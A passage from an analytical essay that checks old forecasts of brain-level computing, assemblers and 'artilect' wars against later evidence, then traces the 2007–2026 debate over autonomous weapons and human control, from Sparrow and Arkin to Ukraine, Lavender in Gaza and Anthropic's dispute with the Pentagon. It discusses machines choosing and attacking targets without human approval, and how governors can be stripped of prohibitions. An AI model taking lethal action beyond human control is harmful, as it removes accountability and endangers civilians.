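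The third step is a guess, since nobody knew whether the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina. Moravec checked it against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But he had no measurement of that efficiency, so many other results would have seemed to fit as well.

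Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his estimate rose a hundredfold between the early 1970s and the late 1990s. An error that large moves the forecast by only a decade, because computers that double in power every 18 months improve a hundredfold in ten years.

De Garis instead multiplied 100 billion neurons by 10,000 connections each and 10 bits a second per connection, which gives 10¹⁶ bits a second. If each of Moravec's instructions handles 32 bits, his estimate for the brain is about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits a second, so the two methods agree to within a factor of about three. Some participants at the 1992 workshop that Vinge described thought single neurons might be far more capable than this, which would put the computers of the day ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Vinge said that in that case hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because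 engineers could not automate the design work. Processor speeds did stall at about that time, but chipmakers kept improving performance by running many processors in parallel.

The research group Epoch AI calculates that by the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations a second. At that price, chips matching de Garis's estimate of the brain's computing power cost about $7,000, and chips matching Moravec's cost about $2,300. Performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. If that continues, chips matching Moravec's estimate will cost $1,000 around the end of 2027. These calculations use peak performance from specification sheets and leave out the cost of the rest of the computer. Even so, Moravec's forecast, which he extrapolated from the retina, has held up very well.

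Joy expected that by 2030 companies would be building large numbers of machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That requires about 20 doublings in 30 years, or one every 18 months. Performance per dollar grew more slowly. An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 graphics chips, the kind that most AI came to use, found that it doubled about every 2.5 years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 4,000 in 30 years. The recent rate, a doubling about every 1.7 years, would give a factor of about 200,000.

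But Joy was writing about a machine's power, regardless of its price. A good personal computer in 2000 did roughly a billion 32-bit calculations a second. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 500,000 times as much, and companies have bought millions of them at $26,000 to $30,000 each. On this measure, Joy's prediction nearly came true several years before the date he gave.

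De Garis's forecast that engineers would store one bit on each atom by about 2020 was much less accurate. A hand-held object would then contain a trillion trillion bits. The largest solid-state drives on sale in the mid-2020s hold about a thousand trillion, a billion times fewer. He also expected each atom to switch in a millionth of a billionth of a second, and so concluded that hand-held artilects would be a trillion trillion times as fast as a brain. At the pace Epoch AI measured, a single chip would take about another 135 years to reach that speed. His political argument doesn't depend on such figures, since people might well fight over a machine only ten times as clever as they are.

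Fast hardware does not by itself make a machine intelligent. Joy, who designed processors, admitted that he had never felt he was working on an intelligent machine. Moravec had better evidence of a connection between computing speed and ability, because he had watched robot programs improve with their computers for decades. A program could follow a white line at a million instructions a second and a road at 100 million. On slower machines, programmers of text-reading software described the shapes of letters by hand, but on faster ones the programs learned unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec concluded that learning would become increasingly important. He imagined large computers at a factory learning from huge sets of data, with the results then copied into many cheaper machines. AI companies now work in much this way.

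Moravec wrongly expected AI research to wait for cheap machines, because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human being when millions of real ones were available. In the last quarter of 2025 alone, buyers spent about $60 billion on the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks. The first powerful systems therefore came from some of the world's largest computing centres, as Vinge's remarks about hardware had implied, and such centres are hard to hide from inspectors.

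### A curve through three wars

De Garis took his prediction that an artilect war would kill billions from a graph of deaths in major wars. It has 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, and then it rises to billions late in the twenty-first century. He gave no equation, but it is easy to reconstruct one. If deaths grew at a constant rate from 1815 to 1945, a period of 130 years, and went on growing at that rate for another 145 years, then

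deaths in 2090 = D₁₉₄₅ × (D₁₉₄₅ ÷ D₁₈₁₅)^(145/130).

If the Second World War killed 50 million people, the ratio is 50 and the answer is about 4 billion deaths. If it killed 100 million, the answer is about 17 billion, which is more than the world's population is ever expected to reach. The United Nations projects a peak of a little over 10 billion in the 2080s.

The starting point, the death toll of the Napoleonic Wars, matters just as much. Historians' estimates often run from about 3.5 million to 6 million when they include civilians and deaths from disease, and de Garis's figures for the world wars include civilians.

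| Deaths in the Napoleonic Wars | Deaths in 2090 if the Second World War killed 50 million | Deaths in 2090 if it killed 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.9 billion | 17 billion |
| 3.5 million | 1.0 billion | 4.2 billion |
| 6 million | 0.5 billion | 2.3 billion |

De Garis's method gives estimates ranging from half a billion deaths to more deaths than there will be people. He also left out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people between 1850 and 1864. With that war included, his graph shows no growth in deaths between the 1860s and 1918.

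In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that, above about 7,000 battle deaths, the chance of a war killing more than x people falls roughly in proportion to x^(−0.53). Since 10^(−0.53) is about 0.3, a war at least ten times as deadly is about 30 per cent as likely, and one a hundred times as deadly about 9 per cent as likely. Under this pattern, occasional enormous wars and long quiet periods are both unsurprising, and an enormous war does not mean that wars are getting larger. Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century before it counted as good evidence of a lasting change.

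In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflict* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb looked at about 2,000 years of wars and found no reliable trend in how often the largest ones occur. They warned that the average death toll of past wars probably understates the danger, because the worst possible wars are too rare to appear in the record. In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller likewise found no long-term decline in how deadly wars become once they start.

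This work gives a better reason than de Garis's curve to worry about a war with a billion deaths, because it doesn't depend on a trend. But such a war could happen in any decade, or never, and the statistics don't connect it with artilects.

### Fingers, water and assemblers

Most of the warnings relied on assemblers as well as AI, and chemists disagreed about whether anyone could build an assembler. The best-known sceptic, Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, wrote in 2001 that "self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world". He argued that an assembler would need several fingers to hold all the atoms involved in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit because they are made of atoms themselves. They would also be sticky, because an atom that had bonded to a finger might not come off. Freitas and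 Merkle, two of Drexler's allies, pointed out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that these objections concern building things mechanically with single atoms and have little to do with self-replication.

Smalley also worried that speculation about the dangers of nanotechnology threatened public support for it, according to C&EN, the American Chemical Society's magazine, which printed an exchange between him and Drexler in December 2003. The magazine gave Joy's essay as an example of such speculation. This concern gave Smalley a reason to prefer "impossible" to "difficult", though it doesn't make his chemistry wrong.

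In an open letter on the Foresight Institute's website, Drexler replied that his assemblers neither had nor needed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, which build molecules in living cells, position reacting parts without them. Smalley then argued that enzymes need water, which would rule out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reports that in June 2004 Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water. That was a fair point against Smalley, but few chemists had studied the question, and the lack of endorsements was not evidence that assemblers would work.

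Drexler also said that people had exaggerated his proposal. He told Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, that atomically precise manufacturing does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object. The military arguments hold without one, because a machine that could make only itself, missiles and a few kinds of sensor would be enough to start Gubrud's arms race.

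The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review that Congress had ordered, avoided taking a side on molecular manufacturing. Its committee found the idea hard to judge because experiments had not yet demonstrated many of its key parts. The members thought scientists could calculate how fast, efficient and accurate such manufacturing might be, but could not predict with confidence what it would achieve. They compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to then-recent studies of space elevators. Engineers went on to build the rockets, but nobody has built the elevator, so readers could take the comparison as support for either view.

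CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has begun the missing experiments using a modified scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image single atoms. Molecules standing upright on a surface act as tools for building on a flat silicon chip above them. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers place a pair of carbon atoms. They first knock two hydrogen atoms off the chosen site and strip a protective iodine atom from the tool. Then they switch off the current and bring the two surfaces together in tiny steps until the carbon bonds to the silicon. When they pull the surfaces apart, the carbon stays on the chip.

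The researchers placed the first pair of carbon atoms where they wanted it in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. They drew an X with 18 carbon atoms and made chains of four by joining further pairs to earlier ones. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers, with success rates between 84 and 97 per cent, so about 70 per cent of attempts at the whole eight-atom pattern should succeed.

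The same tool was less reliable on bare silicon. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that it delivered its carbon in 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. They redesigned the tool to only remove silicon, by replacing a germanium atom near its tip with carbon and shortening its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, which let them take out about ten atoms in sequence.

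Smalley's objections therefore fail as general laws. These tools have no fingers, they let go when their own bond to the carbon is the one that breaks, and they work in a vacuum without water. But he was right that reliable control is difficult, and an assembler is still a very long way off. *Mechanosynthesis*, a newsletter article on the Ottawa experiments, says that they do not amount to an assembler. Cowie and colleagues worked at four degrees above absolute zero and had to find a fresh tool molecule after each transfer.

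An assembler of a billion atoms would have to place more than a million atoms a second to copy itself in Gubrud's figure of fifteen minutes. Without error correction, it would have an even chance of making a perfect copy only if it misplaced no more than about one atom in 1.4 billion. The Ottawa team's carbon transfers fail between 3 and 16 per cent of the time. In 2000, Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not happened by 2026.

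### Thirteen years of the Cold War

Several of the writers used nuclear weapons as their main historical evidence, and Gubrud relied on them most. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* he wrote that the Cuban missile crisis came within a few accidents or bad decisions of a nuclear holocaust. President Kennedy did not follow his military advisers' recommendation to attack Cuba at once. The Soviet commander there had standing orders to respond to an attack with tactical nuclear weapons.

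Soviet documents have since shown that Moscow told the commander on 22 October 1962 to prepare his defence without the nuclear weapons, and on 27 October again forbade him to use them without permission. But his officers had the warheads close at hand and might have ignored the order. Also on 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval. The crisis is therefore stronger evidence that governments can lose control of their own forces than that they will deliberately fire first.

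Gubrud also argued that if crises occur at random, a global war eventually becomes likely as long as armed states keep threatening one another. The arithmetic is sound, since a 1 per cent annual chance of nuclear war compounds to 63 per cent over a century. But the argument does not include an estimate of the annual risk, and the historical record narrows the range only a little. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting from the first Soviet test in 1949 to 2026 without a nuclear war is 46 per cent, so the absence of one is unsurprising. At 5 per cent a year, the chance is only 2 per cent, so the average annual risk was probably below 5 per cent.

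In the only nuclear arms race between superpowers, tests were easy to detect because, as Joy noted, they released radioactivity that was easy to measure. The United States knew about the 1949 Soviet test within weeks because its aircraft collected the dust. Training a dangerous AI system releases no such evidence, so a government's rivals may learn of the system late, or may fear one that does not exist. In this respect, the Cold War probably makes an AI race look safer than it would be.

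### Experts who relied on one another

Vinge, Gubrud and Joy all expected computers to match the brain within a few decades, but their forecasts were not independent. Vinge reported that most participants at the 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate, Gubrud cited a 1988 book by Moravec, and Joy relied on Moravec and Kurzweil. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence beyond Moravec's own opinion, although that opinion turned out to be a good one.

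Joy relied on other people's judgment more than he seems to have noticed. Around 1990, conversations with physicists convinced him that nanotechnology might never work, or at least not soon, and in 1999 he changed his mind on the word of one other physicist, Brosl Hasslacher. To show the scale of the danger, he quoted the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of getting through. Joy didn't mention that Leslie was writing about the next five centuries. Spread evenly over that time, a 30 per cent risk is about 7 chances in 10,000 each year, which is still alarming but gives people much longer to act.

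Joy also consulted Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who disagreed with him. Hillis thought people would merge with their machines gradually and get used to the change. Joy reported this view fairly but gave it little weight.

Katja Grace and colleagues later sought forecasts from many experts at once, surveying 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. The field had not advanced by 13 years in one year, so the answers probably reflected the latest news as much as settled knowledge. Surveying many experts limits the influence of any one person's unusual views, but it helps little when the same event surprises them all.

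### AI arrives without assemblers

General-purpose AI nevertheless arrived at roughly the time Vinge and Moravec had forecast. By 2026 a single commercial system could write software, prove new theorems and carry out parts of a research project. They deserve some credit, but so many people have predicted thinking machines that some were bound to get the date about right. Vinge quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine would probably appear before the end of the century. Moravec thought in 1974 that an Apollo-scale effort could provide enough computing power in about ten years. His later forecast was more persuasive because it was based on decades of computer prices.

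Hardly any of the writers foresaw how engineers would build advanced AI. De Garis called nanotechnology the "enabling technology" for artilects. He expected tiny robots to reveal how the brain works, and engineers to then evolve brain-like circuits by trial and selection. Joy had thought that chips might stop improving in about 2010, and expected molecular electronics to keep them improving. Freitas and Merkle named computers as the product that assemblers would most obviously improve. Instead, engineers used silicon chips from ordinary factories to train neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers, on huge amounts of text and other data. De Garis was right, however, that people would build such machines without understanding them very well.

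One of Gubrud's worst cases was assemblers arriving after advanced AI. If assemblers turn out to be possible, the two technologies are now on course to arrive in that order.

Current systems still fall short of Gubrud's definition of AGI, which covered running a mine as well as analysing intelligence data. They have advanced much further in computer work than in manual work. AI research is mostly computer work, so the feedback Good and Vinge predicted, in which machines help build better machines, would probably begin there.

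The speedup from this feedback depends on how much of the research AI takes over. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.33 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.75). At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes when AI takes over the last few tasks.

Those jobs may also be the hardest, since they involve deciding what is worth investigating and judging what the results mean. AI can therefore save researchers a lot of time without causing Good's intelligence explosion.

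### The arguments that remain

Drexler's scenario of a race decided in days, Gubrud's ocean full of fighting machines, Treder's portable weapons factories and the nanotechnology in Joy's essay all depend on assemblers. Joy's fear of engineered disease holds up without them, because pathogens already copy themselves.

One kind of rapid copying did arrive. A trained AI model is a file, and its owner can run as many copies as there are chips to run them on, much as Gubrud had predicted. Epoch AI's figures give a rough estimate of how fast that limit is rising. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, spending on AI chips grew about sixteenfold and performance per dollar about two and a half times, so the computing power sold each quarter grew about fortyfold, doubling roughly every six months.

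A buyer outnumbered three to one would be about ten months behind, according to the formula for starting late. That implies much faster growth than in any ordinary industry, but on a much slower timescale than fifteen minutes. The growth also depends on money and a small number of chip factories, which can't copy themselves. A government that fears a rival's lead in AI has months to respond and can see the buildings under construction.

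The argument about faster weapons design has grown stronger, because AI now does some real research. But somebody must still build and test each weapon, and the Ottawa experiments show how slow physical work can be even with very good designs. Drexler's argument about rulers who no longer need their people has also come partly true. Software can already monitor a population's conversations, but a ruler who wants to replace his soldiers needs robots that can operate in rough field conditions.

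A government could start a preventive war merely because it believed that a rival was about to become invincible, so this danger never depended on assemblers. Adams described another danger that did not depend on them, that weapons would be so fast that commanders would hand over their decisions one at a time. This requires no superintelligence or new physics, and armies were already buying the first such weapons when he wrote.

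## Autonomous weapons as a question of law and human control, 2007 to 2026

In 2007 the US Army sent three small tracked robots with machine guns to Iraq. Soldiers steered them by remote control, and there is no public record that the robots ever fired in combat. South Korea was testing a sentry gun for its border with North Korea that could detect an intruder by itself. Both machines were far less capable than the superhuman minds in earlier warnings, but they already existed, and they attracted the interest of philosophers, lawyers and diplomats who had paid little attention to those warnings.

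Gubrud had asked what would happen to deterrence once AI could run a war. The newcomers asked the narrower questions of whether a fairly unintelligent machine could lawfully kill a single person, and who would be to blame if it killed the wrong one.

### Who is to blame when a robot kills the wrong people

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, set out the problem of blame in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would cost too much. If a human pilot did this, a court could try him for a war crime. Sparrow thought nobody could fairly stand trial for the machine's decision:

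- The programmers may have warned the army that the machine would sometimes choose the wrong targets. The more it decides for itself, the less they control what it does, much as parents stop being responsible for grown children.
- The commander who sent it accepted some risk, but if the machine really chooses its own targets, his orders did not determine whom it killed.
- The machine made the choice, but there is no point in punishing something that cannot suffer.

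Sparrow argued that using such weapons would be wrong because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He compared the weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to do terrible things but too immature to be held fully responsible.

The argument that nobody could be blamed for a robot's killings applies only to a machine independent enough to free its commander from blame but not enough of a person to take the blame itself. Most real weapons are nothing like this. If an officer fires a missile that he knows loses its target once in fifty launches, a court can ask whether the risk was reasonable, and it could ask the same about a robot. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that a weapon should be judged by whether it spreads the risks of war fairly, and that governments could regulate its failure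 rate.

Human armies also leave many deaths unpunished. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which its crew had mistaken for a Taliban position, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 personnel and charged none with a crime. Still, investigators could ask them what they had known and when. Sparrow's worry is reasonable to the extent that a machine leaves investigators fewer people to question.

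### Whether a machine can obey the laws of war

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, objected that robots could not follow the law. The law requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, and forbids attacks if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Sharkey argued from 2007 onwards that cameras and heat sensors could find people but could not tell who was a civilian, especially in wars against insurgents without uniforms. Programmers could not solve this with a rule, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions mostly defines civilians as people who are not combatants. There is also no formula for how many civilian deaths would be excessive in an attack on a target such as a bridge.

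Even a fairly accurate robot would do badly where fighters are rare. Suppose one adult in a hundred in a town is a fighter, and the robot classifies 95 per cent of both fighters and civilians correctly. Among 10,000 adults, it would mark 95 of the 100 fighters and 495 of the 9,900 civilians as fighters, so about five of every six people it marked would be civilians.

Image recognition has improved greatly since Sharkey began writing. His point about sensors now applies much less to tanks and warships, which civilians rarely own, than to people. Software can now recognise a rifle very well, but in many countries a man carrying one may be a civilian guarding his sheep.

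Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose work the US Army funded, thought the critics were comparing robots with an ideal soldier. In a 2006 Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to mistreating them. He argued that robots do not panic or want revenge, and that a robot can hold its fire until somebody shoots at it, because its owner can accept losing it.

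Arkin designed a program called an ethical governor, which checks each proposed shot. It allows the shot only if the orders require an attack on that kind of target and no prohibition applies. It then looks for the weapon and position likely to do the least harm to civilians. In one simulated mission, the governor stopped a drone from firing on enemy fighters who had gathered in a cemetery.

His comparison with real soldiers is fair, but the governor can prevent an attack on a cemetery only if other software has recognised the cemetery, and Sharkey said robots lacked that ability. The governor would also enforce whatever rules its owner loaded. An oppressive state of the kind Drexler described could delete the prohibitions, and the robot would then carry out, without fear or anger, a massacre that some soldiers would refuse to commit.

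### The committee that joined the two debates

In September 2009 Sharkey and Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with the philosopher Peter Asaro and Jürgen Altmann, the physicist who had studied military nanotechnology. Gubrud joined later. The committee's early aims included bans on robot weapons in space and on nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles. These bans have more to do with stability between states than with whether weapons can recognise civilians.

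Gubrud and Altmann also considered how to enforce a ban. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), they proposed that a country should record what the operator saw and did in every remote-controlled attack. It would keep the recording secret but immediately give a treaty organisation its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anybody alters the recording. If another country later alleged that a machine had acted alone, the accused country could produce the recording and show that it matched the code.

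This would be good evidence about past attacks, but it would not show that a drone was unable to fight by itself, since a software update could add that ability overnight. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast AI with two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can yet distinguish programs by what they are intended to do.

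Altmann returned to Gubrud's crisis argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), written with the political scientist Frank Sauer. They imagined two hostile swarms operating close together, each programmed to respond at once to an attack. Nobody could test how the two sets of software would behave together, because rivals do not share their code or hold joint exercises. A comparable case was the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs helped to cut American share prices by almost a tenth within minutes. The comparison is limited because share prices soon recovered, whereas missiles cannot be called back after launch.

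Such a standoff would need extremely reliable machines. If two navies each kept 1,000 of them running in the same strait, the machines would operate for a total of about 17.5 million hours a year. Even if each machine mistook a harmless manoeuvre for an attack only once in a million hours, there would be 17 or 18 false alarms a year. Any of these could start a battle if the machines were allowed to fire back without human approval.

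### A Pentagon rule with a flexible word in it

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. Their report, *Losing Humanity*, describes a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person would understand the scene, but a robot might detect one person charging and two others with weapons.

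The Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, is dated two days later. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it aimed to reduce the chance of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", including failures caused by coding errors, enemy hacking and human mistakes. Parnas and CPSR had earlier voiced the same fear that the machines would go wrong. The directive has no rule about the strategic effects of autonomous weapons that work as intended.

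United States policy has never banned autonomous weapons. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. The current directive, which the Department of Defense issued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term. A commander who sends a weapon into an area, knowing what it is likely to attack there, may have exercised enough judgment even if nobody approves each target. The policy does not cover mines or cyberweapons. Gubrud complained in 2013 that an earlier version amounted to a plan for building killer robots at full speed. That was harsh, since the reviews could stop a bad weapon, but he was right that the wording permits a great deal.

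An official quoted on the website of DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme, described the 2023 revision as "a clarification, not a major change". A larger change may be coming. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year. Senator Ruben Gallego, a former marine, objected that a hasty rewrite could lead to American troops being killed by their own weapons. He added that an enemy might trick such weapons into killing civilians so that allied governments would close their bases to American forces.

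The 90 days ended in early September. No replacement seems to have appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, and it explains how officials may approve autonomous weapons. However, a defence official says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

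The Senate Armed Services Committee wants some of these rules in law, where a defence secretary could not rewrite them alone. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's draft would require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and records of how the software chose its targets. The Pentagon would also have to log near misses. But the draft also urges the military to make the most of autonomous weapons, and the House version is vaguer. Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

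### The arms-race argument returns

States began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike indiscriminately. Campaigners had one encouraging precedent in the convention's 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people, adopted before any army had used such lasers widely. But blinding lasers were a minor weapon that no military badly wanted. The CCW also decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

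The talks were mostly about law until July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers had signed it, along with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. They warned that if any major power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". They expected these weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because the weapons need no rare materials and any serious military could mass-produce them. The weapons would then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords.

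The letter combines Gubrud's race between states with Joy's fear of small groups, but it describes a different catastrophe from either. Kalashnikovs have killed far more people than nuclear weapons have, but over many decades and many wars, and they have never threatened to end civilisation. An arms race that spreads such a weapon is very bad for people in weak states, but it gives the great powers little reason to attack each other suddenly.

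The signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control". Neither "offensive" nor "meaningful" has an obvious definition. Since the 1990s, Israel had been selling the Harpy, a weapon that circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects. A person chooses when and where to launch it, and both supporters and opponents of a ban can cite the Harpy as evidence for their position.

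### A million drones in a container

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the letter's organisers, argued that autonomous weapons would be weapons of mass destruction because they are "scalable". They need no operator, so a few people could launch as many as they could buy. Killing a million people with rifles would take an army, because each rifle needs someone to fire it.

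He took this case to the CCW in November 2017 with a short film, *Slaughterbots*, in which palm-sized drones recognise faces and kill with a few grams of explosive. In his BBC Reith Lectures of 2021 he said that a shipping container could hold a million lethal weapons. He also thought they would be more tempting to use than nuclear bombs, because they would leave buildings standing and an attacker could select victims by age, ethnicity or uniform.

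A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, so a million drones would fit only if each took up no more than 67 cubic centimetres, the volume of a cube about four centimetres on each side. If each folded drone measured 10 by 10 by 4 centimetres, the container would hold about 170,000. Even if 95 per cent of those failed, the rest could still kill more than 8,000 people.

Paul Scharre, a former soldier who had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, replied in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017). He thought armies would develop defences such as jammers and nets, and that governments had no reason to mass-produce drones for terrorists. He also argued that a treaty would not stop terrorists from assembling a few from commercial parts. Russell and three colleagues answered that nobody had a defence that could protect a whole city, and that a ban would stop large factories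 even if it missed small workshops.

The physical limits of small drones help defenders a little. The Black Hornet, a 33-gram reconnaissance helicopter that several armies use, flies for about 25 minutes and has a range of about two kilometres, so somebody would have to deliver the container close to the victims. Walls and closed windows would stop many small drones. Russell has the better argument about the treaty, because it would leave terrorists without a perfected weapon to copy, as would Joy's partial relinquishment.

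Small groups have so far carried out drone attacks effectively enough with human pilots. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite 5 drone attacks by Mexican cartels in 2020, 107 in 2021 and 260 in the first half of 2023. They point out that what has spread is human skill in flying drones. If software replaced that skill, Russell's argument would become much more pressing.

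### What people still decided in Libya, Ukraine and Gaza

The first supposed case of a robot hunting people was in Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that, a year earlier, drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating soldiers. The panel said the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anybody while operating alone. The manufacturer insisted that a person had to choose the target. Somebody certainly decided to launch the drones at the soldiers, but it is still unknown whether anybody chose the individual victims.

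The evidence from Ukraine is much better. Both sides fly small explosive drones with a video link, and the pilot normally steers until impact. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small explosive drones failed to reach their targets, but that drones still caused most Russian equipment losses. Jamming is a common reason for failure, so engineers have added software that takes over for the last few hundred metres, after the pilot has picked the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington reported that this could raise the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

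In that arrangement a person still decides what to attack. But an army under attack will find it hard to refuse a fivefold improvement, and the next improvement is to let the drone look for a target after it loses contact with its pilot. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its drones had already done this on a small scale and could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment. This is the gradual handover that Adams predicted, though it has been slower than campaigners feared. In November 2026, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that drones able to strike independently were still not in widespread use.

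Cheap drones flown by people have also threatened nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and attacked airfields used by nuclear-capable bombers. American officials estimated that the drones hit as many as 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Ukraine said that each drone had its own pilot. The attack illustrates in a small way what Russell meant by scale, because an attack with 10,000 drones would have needed 10,000 pilots unless the drones could fly themselves.

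In Gaza, software recommended targets and people carried out the attacks. Citing six intelligence officers, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) reported in +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that early in the war, military personnel spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew that the system was wrong about a tenth of the time. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

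If the officers' account is right, checking every name took about 206 hours, or just over five weeks' work for one person, and some 3,700 of the names were wrong. Because people set the rules on acceptable civilian deaths, approved the targets and dropped the bombs, this does not meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, and a ban on such weapons would not cover it. Sparrow's problem appears here in a different form. Many people could be blamed, but each could say that he had relied on the machine or on his orders.

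### A company tries to set the limit

In 2026 the argument about human control led to a contract dispute between the US military and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic let the military use its model, Claude, but prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". This term was broad, because no American law bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them.

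Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the appeals court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

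The department argued that it could not depend on a supplier that could change the model's behaviour. It also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. According to press reports in the court record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic said that the episode reflected a misunderstanding and that it had no remote "kill switch".

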